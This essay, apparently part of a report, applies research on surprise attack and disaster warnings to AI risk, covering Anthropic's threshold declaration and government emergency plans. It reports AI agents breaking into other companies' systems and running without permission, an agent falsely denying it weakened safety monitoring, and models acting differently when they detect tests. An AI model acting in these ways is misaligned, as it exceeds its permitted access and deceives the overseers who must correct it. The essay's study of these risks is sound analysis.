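*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects most of this story. Using minutes of government and general staff meetings, it argues that Israeli leaders did not consider war imminent that spring and that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. On this account, the government's real response was to tell the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer, but the instruction went unheeded when the time came.

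If that is right, Israel never had an expensive false alarm in May, so the case can't be evidence that one made its leaders complacent. It is better evidence that it is hard to tell whether a warning was correct once people have acted on it. Writers who can consult the minutes and both sides' memoirs still disagree about whether an attack was coming, while Elazar's colleagues had to judge him within months and without Egyptian accounts.

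The same difficulty arises whenever a precaution works, even when there is no enemy. If no disaster follows OpenAI's decision to slow development of Astra, nobody will be able to tell whether the delay prevented one, though the company will know roughly what the delay cost.

### Saving a deception for when it matters

A means of surprise, such as a trusted double agent or a broken code, may be useless once the enemy discovers it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, worked out when a rational government should risk using one and when it should save it for something more important.

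He illustrated the choice with a dice game. His results match one in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can either stop and collect $3 for every spot on the die or pay to roll again. A player who always stops after the first roll makes $7 on average, while one who waits for a three or higher makes $8.25. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, which cost $21, to win $18.

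In Axelrod's model, the best policy is similarly to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold and then use the deception. The British did something like this with German spies they had turned into double agents. They let the agents send a good deal of accurate information, which made the Germans trust them more as they checked it, and then used the agents to mislead Hitler about where the Allies would land in 1944.

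A long record of correctly predicting an opponent in small matters is therefore weak evidence that predictions will be right in a large one. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become high. He also thought that better technology for observing an opponent might increase the potential for deception. People rely more on an excellent instrument, so an opponent gains more by using it to deceive them.

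Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues told him war was coming, and he denied it. He was wrong only twice, so if he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time. His record would have looked excellent in the summer of 1914, just before the First World War began.

Axelrod's model assumes that the stakes don't depend on whether anyone uses the deception, but the people who design an arrangement can sometimes control the stakes. He suggests that treaties divide troop withdrawals into stages of roughly equal importance, so that neither side has one especially good moment to cheat. A bank could likewise widen an AI system's permissions gradually instead of moving the system straight from a trial to running all the bank's payments. The bank would still have to track the system's combined permissions,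 since many small permissions can add up to a large one.

### Accurate information that didn't help

Israel received eleven war warnings from foreign intelligence sources in September 1973 alone. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew in to tell the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Shlaim (1976) looked for psychological and organisational reasons why Israel misread Arab intentions despite having ample and accurate information.

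Betts also mostly blames the people who receive warnings. He thinks leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and that reorganising the intelligence services cannot fix this. Appointing a devil's advocate, for example, may create new problems while solving old ones. Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, similarly found that more information does not necessarily prevent surprise.

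Handel observed that the riskier an attack looks, the less the target expects it, which makes it less risky. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise* applies this to Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier, and border monitors reported rehearsals. Officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic because they imagined Hamas fighting an alert Israeli army, but Hamas intended to take the army by surprise.

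People can make the same mistake when they judge a warning about AI. An official may doubt that an AI agent could do serious damage because they assume engineers are watching and would stop it. But nobody noticed at first when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

Any count of successful surprise attacks probably misses some of the successful warnings, because an attack that a government cancels after losing surprise is much harder to find in the archives than one that starts a war. This limits the claim by Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. American and British intelligence also correctly warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, although Copple says that Germany and France were caught off guard because they didn't believe Putin was serious.

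Handel advised planning as if there would be no warning. Israel's plans in 1973 counted on about 48 hours' notice, but definite word of the attack arrived less than ten hours before it began and gave the wrong time. Copple recommends basing military plans on ambiguous warnings instead of waiting for an unambiguous one. For AI, this would mean limiting what a system can access before anyone has evidence that it is dangerous.

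Some precautions can increase the danger. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) analysed how two sides might each become more likely to strike because each fears that the other is afraid enough to strike first. A warning that a rival country is close to a decisive lead in AI could similarly lead both countries to hurry and test less. Limiting an AI system's permissions at home gives a rival much less reason for alarm.

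### Whether AI models react to being tested

Everything so far concerns human enemies, who have intentions and know that someone is looking for them. It is much less clear whether current AI systems are adaptive hazards.

Recent models often recognise that they may be under evaluation, which makes test results harder to interpret, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues explain in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment for this reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Evaluations are the nearest substitute for the visible signs of a natural hazard, so officials who could not rely on them would have little other evidence.

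If a model behaves well only when a situation resembles a test, a clean result is like the case in the second row of the table and should not change the official's estimate. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there will have no consequences. An evaluator would then report a danger that might not arise in ordinary use.

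A model can recognise a test without planning to pass it dishonestly. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could tell tests from ordinary use, not whether they tend to act on the difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave differently when they detect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in open models, though it examined the behaviour in depth in just one of them.

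*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, more broadly. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers wrote down their animals' most impressive signs and seldom asked how often such signs would occur by chance. A famous sixteen-sign sentence by a chimpanzee called Nim was mostly repeated requests for an orange. Herb Terrace, who worked with Nim, then analysed recordings of the sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the chimpanzee.

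Some AI experiments raise similar doubts. In one that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then gave it a chance to break a rule. A model that breaks the rule might be pursuing a goal of its own, or it might be following the instruction. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, but they want studies with control conditions and a clear statement of what a more ordinary explanation would predict.

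They wrote before the incidents of 2026, when agents misbehaved outside staged experiments. These incidents make it harder to attribute all such misbehavior to the experimenters. But even the OpenAI agent's false denial that it had weakened safety monitoring doesn't by itself show that it had a plan.

A clean result on a single test is uninformative if the model behaves well only under test conditions, whatever the cause. The cause matters a great deal once evaluators improve the test. A more realistic test should fix the problem if the model is merely responding to exam-like wording, but a model that is pursuing a goal may adjust to the new test too, as Egypt adjusted by planning a war that didn't depend on its air force.

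To find out whether a model that recognises tests is responding strategically, researchers could give it pairs of equally difficult tasks that differ only in whether they look like a test. If its behaviour doesn't change, recognition is probably harmless. If it does change, they could check whether the changes serve the same end across unrelated tasks, as a plan would, or vary with the wording. They could also check whether the changes depend on the stakes. In Axelrod's model, a strategic opponent has more reason to deceive as the stakes rise. Sensitivity to wording should have no particular connection with stakes.

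That last comparison is seriously limited because evaluators can't safely stage a real high-stakes situation, and a model may recognise an artificial one. The most useful evidence would therefore come from comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests and in ordinary work. If the two rates were similar over many tasks, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Developers hold most of the records needed for that comparison.

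### People who misuse AI

People who misuse AI can adapt even if AI systems never do. If one company closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can open another elsewhere. Before the attack of October 2023, Hamas discussed its plans only through couriers and secure landlines, while its members said openly, on systems they knew were compromised, that they did not want to fight. Research on surprise attack applies directly to people who misuse AI, without any assumption about what goes on inside a model.

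A public warning about AI misuse also reaches people who might misuse the model. If a company announces that its model gives dangerous help with a particular task, customers and officials will know to be careful, but some readers will learn what to try. The company may therefore have to leave out details that a hurricane forecaster could include, since publishing a forecast doesn't make the storm more dangerous.

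A company that closes a user's account without explanation still reveals something, because the user can guess which behaviour it detected. Governments that had broken enemy codes in the Second World War also had to choose between acting on what they learned and hiding that they knew it. Historians still argue over whether Britain left Coventry undefended against German bombers in 1940 to protect its codebreaking, and Axelrod cites two who reject the story. A company that keeps watching a dangerous user may learn more about what that person intends, but it also gives them more time to do harm.

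## What an AI warning would have to say, and to whom

When a company leaves details out of a warning to avoid helping a dangerous user, it makes the warning harder for everyone else to act on. Mileti and Peek list five things that officials should tell people near a nuclear plant in an emergency: who is issuing the warning, what the hazard is, where it will strike, how much time is left and what to do. The National Academies give the same list for public warnings in general.

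These two sources are not fully independent, because the National Academies cite Mileti and Sorensen's 1990 review for the list, and Mileti also co-wrote the nuclear paper. Still, anyone can check a message against the list by asking what information a listener would have to phone someone to get.

### Two invented warnings

The table shows how officials might warn of a hurricane and of a suspected loss of control at a frontier developer, here called Company A.

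| Element | Hurricane | Suspected loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Source | This is the mayor of Port Ellis, speaking with the county emergency manager and the National Weather Service. | This is the Department of Commerce, speaking with Company A and two outside evaluators who have seen its records. |
| Hazard | The storm will push the sea ten feet above normal. That is deep enough to flood ground floors and sweep cars off the road. | AI agents that Company A uses for research may be running without permission on computers it does not control. They can break into networks. We do not know what they will do next. |
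| Place | Everyone between the beach and Highway 12 is in danger. The water will not reach homes north of the highway, so people there should stay put. | We have found the agents at two cloud providers. We cannot say that any other network is safe. |
| Time | The road out will flood at about 8 p.m. tomorrow. Be north of the highway by 4 p.m. | The agents have been running for at least nine days. We do not know when they might do damage. |
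| What to do | Drive north on Route 9 to Millbrook High School. If you have no car, walk to the nearest fire station, and a bus will take you. | Cloud providers should search for the files on our list and phone us before deleting them. Power companies and banks should cut off Company A's agents by 6 p.m. today. We have no advice for the public. |

A town knows before hurricane season that its mayor will announce any warning, but with AI it may take days to work out who has something to announce. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, describes how OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions during their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own. Until then, Hugging Face could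 have warned others about an intruder, but nobody could have told them which company's agents to look for.

Mileti and Peek say a warning should describe both the event and how it could hurt people. If radioactive material might escape, for example, officials should say so and explain that it would drift downwind like a cloud, so that people can see why they should close their car windows. Officials could describe the event in the AI warning fairly well. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Officials would struggle to explain how a rogue deployment could hurt people, since none has yet caused a disaster. But if they knew that the agents were getting in with stolen passwords, they could say so, and a bank could change its passwords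 without knowing what the agents would do next.

A warning should also tell people outside the danger zone that they are safe, because otherwise some will leave and block the roads. For AI, a list of products and connections would be more useful than a map. A power company can check whether it uses Company A's agents or rents computers from either cloud provider. If it does neither, it is probably safer, but officials can't promise that the agents haven't reached it another way.

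They also can't give a time of impact, though they can still set a deadline for acting. Mileti and Peek advise officials to sound certain about what they have decided even when they are uncertain about the hazard. In one of their sample messages, officials admit that they can't tell whether a reactor will explode but recommend that everyone within two miles leave now. The National Academies add that officials can point out in a warning that experts agree on what people should do, even while details of the hazard are changing. That could help with AI, because LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the risk of extinction but might well agree that someone should switch off an agent running on a stranger's server.

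### What a household can do

The advice in a warning has to be very specific. Mileti and Peek point out that some people told to evacuate will go only as far as the front yard. The National Academies report that people respond more readily when they know exactly what to do and how to do it.

The instructions in the AI warning are specific too, but only cloud providers, power companies and banks can carry them out. A family can stop using Company A's chatbot, but that would not affect agents already running elsewhere.

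A family can prepare for some of the consequences, though. If the agents might disrupt electricity or card payments, the family can follow the usual advice for a long power cut and keep some cash, drinking water and a battery radio at home. Officials could give this advice without having to persuade anyone that AI threatens humanity. These preparations would not stop the agents and would be little use against a biological weapon.

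An AI warning has to pass through more groups, because organisations must take most of the useful steps. At a nuclear plant, staff usually notify officials, who decide whether the danger justifies warning the public and what people should do. For AI, the officials would then also have to persuade the companies that run cloud services, banks and power grids to act.

Suppose an AI warning works only if the developer notices the problem, the government confirms it, an operator gets the message, and the operator agrees to act. If each step has an 80% chance of happening on time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 41%. A family on the Texas coast can also hear about a storm from television or a neighbour, so it doesn't depend on a single chain of steps.

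Mileti and Peek recommend dedicated phone lines and radios for nuclear emergencies, because ordinary phones may be busy or fail in the same accident. An AI agent inside a company's network might be able to read emails about how to remove it, so the company would need a channel outside that network to reach officials. Mileti and Peek also found that people work together better in a crisis if they already know one another, and suggest that plant staff and officials hold joint exercises or play sport together.

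### Alarm without a plan

People who are worried about a hazard but can't do anything about it tend to look for more information. After Mount St. Helens became active in 1980, most people in the area listened for news of it on the radio at least four times a day for weeks. Checking this often is sensible if people will eventually learn from the news when to leave, but it is less useful if they will just hear again that experts are investigating.

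A 1965 experiment by Howard Leventhal and colleagues at Yale shows how much a concrete plan can add to the effect of a frightening message. Students read a booklet recommending a tetanus vaccination, in either a frightening or a milder version. Some also got a campus map with the health centre marked and had to work out when they could go. About 28% of the students with a plan got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those without one. The frightening version affected what students said about the vaccination but made no clear difference to whether they got it. Each group had only about 30 students, so the figures are imprecise, but the difference is large. Most of these final-year students must already have known where the health centre was, so the map probably gave them little new information.

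People can also deal with fear by avoiding the subject, perhaps by turning off the news or deciding that the experts are exaggerating. Evidence for this comes mainly from research on health campaigns, where frightening messages provoke the most defensive reactions in people who doubt they can protect themselves. In disasters, there is better evidence that people seek information than that they avoid it. Avoidance might help explain why many voters think AI could cause extinction but few call it a top issue, although they may just care more about the cost of living.

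Officials therefore shouldn't expect a more frightening AI warning to prompt more action. They also shouldn't announce a danger and tell people not to worry. Mileti and Peek call that inconsistent and suggest asking people to watch for further information instead. The last line of the AI warning would be better if it advised people to prepare for a power cut and gave the time of the next announcement.

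### Triggers agreed in advance

A power company would find it easier to obey a request to disconnect an AI system if it had agreed beforehand on the conditions for doing so. The accident at Three Mile Island led to a similar arrangement at US nuclear plants, which now use a four-level emergency scale. Operators declare a level when instrument readings or events at the plant match those on a written list, and they must notify state and local officials within 15 minutes of declaring it. At the highest level, they must also recommend a protective action for people nearby.

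AI companies have borrowed part of this idea. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe the general form as an "if-then commitment", under which a developer must have certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, who set out this form, argued that people could agree to such commitments without agreeing on whether a catastrophe was imminent. This would avoid much of the disagreement between experts, provided they could agree on when a model had reached the capability threshold.

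Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress is a good test case. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI helps to double the pace of progress.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 in a year, doubling the pace multiplies them by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic must compare the new pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the pace it would now expect without that help. It must also consider it plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely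 that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

Nobody can measure the pace Anthropic would now achieve without AI, because its researchers use AI every day. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times. That estimate is so uncertain that its difference from the threshold of 2 means almost nothing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

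### Who declares it

Someone therefore has to make a judgment, and under Anthropic's policy the company makes it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. Outside reviewers can disagree in public, as METR (2026) did in May when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

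Anthropic's policy allows it to declare the threshold met if it observes or expects the doubling. When it did so in November, it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had publicly reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading.

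A good reason to let a company act on a forecast is that benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Mayors likewise order evacuations before the water arrives. But residents can compare a mayor's forecast with others, while Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. The November filing also doesn't identify those models or specify how much faster progress will be or when.

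The announcement was easy to miss. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in Anthropic's filings for its share offering. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it included its determination that it had met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. To learn of it, a power company would have had to read an amended share prospectus, which contained no instructions.

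### What follows from the trigger

Under the policy, once this threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to assess its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports on all this work, with at least one outside review.

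Anthropic also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do this. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had completed this goal by 6 October, a month before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic deserves credit for finishing early, but that meant the declaration could add little to this part of the plan.

None of these steps requires Anthropic to slow down. Its policy on pausing was stricter until February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. It dropped this commitment because it thought that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. It now promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that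 no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's reasoning is partly persuasive. A promise to stop does little good if a company will drop it when competitors catch up, and smaller promises that it keeps may do more. But the change removed the part of the trigger most like an evacuation order. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who worries that without yes-or-no thresholds, danger could build up gradually in a "frog-boiling effect".

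A company that writes its own thresholds can revise them. In March 2025, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Its July 2026 policy refers instead to replacing the whole research staff. Anthropic publishes such changes and may have good reasons for them, since early thresholds were partly guesswork, but nobody outside the company has to approve them. Anthropic thinks the best way to put its stricter recommendations for the industry into practice would probably be to have outside bodies oversee all frontier developers.

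Some triggers would need less judgment. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes that governments escalate immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a developer loses control of a model. A theft, if detected, is easier to recognise than a doubling in the pace of research.

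The warning scale proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is also based on events. Signs seen only in research or controlled tests count as level 1, and isolated incidents in ordinary use can count as level 2. If governments had already adopted such a scale and decided what each level required, Australian officials could have asked which level the Medicare breach had reached instead of arguing about how alarmed to be.

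### Who would warn whom

Governments could attach stronger consequences to a trigger than a company can, because they can apply those consequences to every developer. The proposals in the table come from the United States, Europe and China. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) contains the proposals from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. Somani and colleagues' proposals come from the research organisation RAND. For China, the table combines existing guidelines with the additions that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

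| Plan | Who looks for danger | Whom they warn | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Developers, using shared criteria and better tests; governments help to track computing resources | Governments, possibly under mandatory reporting rules; employees can use protected channels | Developers follow escalation procedures they have practised and use containment measures prepared in advance |
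| CNAS | Developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI | CAISI, as the lead agency for AI risks, and a national security working group | Agencies use contingency plans and incident playbooks written with AI companies |
| China's four phases, with additions by Zhang and colleagues | Developers, regulators and companies that rent out computing power | Regulators, through dedicated channels, and sometimes the public | Developers restrict the model, computing providers cut off its hardware, and investigators then review what went wrong |

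All three plans rely heavily on the developer to notice the danger and report it. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants in a simulated crisis named pre-agreed thresholds among their priorities. They also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. That is hard to settle during an emergency, when the country that most needs the warning may be a rival.

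CNAS wants CAISI to lead on AI risks and the White House to help run the working group, with plans ready so that the government can change policy quickly. It also wants officials to draft rules for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails. Chatham House also argues for preparing international responses in advance, because improvising them entirely during an AI crisis would probably take too long.

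Employees may know about a danger before their company reports it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which worried staff at a leading developer see an AI system speeding up its own development but don't know whom in government to call. It recommends a hotline staffed by people who would understand such a call, along with regular drills and agreed triggers for emergency plans.

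Easterly adds a step that the other American proposals leave less clear. She wants company and intelligence experts to meet every week and send their assessment to a single White House official, who could order more tests or convene an emergency response. The official would be somewhat like a person in a safety vest who gets people moving when an alarm has failed. The proposal still leaves open whether the official could make a private bank disconnect an AI system.

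China's general emergency system divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then deal with the emergency itself, and finally rebuild. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI and define four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules still deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They would add tests for catastrophic risks and require developers to decide in advance what they will do at each threshold.

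A warning can be effective when it reaches organisations that can act on it, as happened in China in early 2026. An open-source AI agent called OpenClaw had spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency response team warned that the agent could misinterpret its instructions and delete emails or important production data. Regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

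That warning named a product and explained how it could cause harm. An organisation could follow the advice by restricting or removing one piece of software. The regulators also had authority over the agencies and companies they were restricting. Such an order would be much harder to give for agents already running on servers in several countries, or for a system that a hospital couldn't work without.
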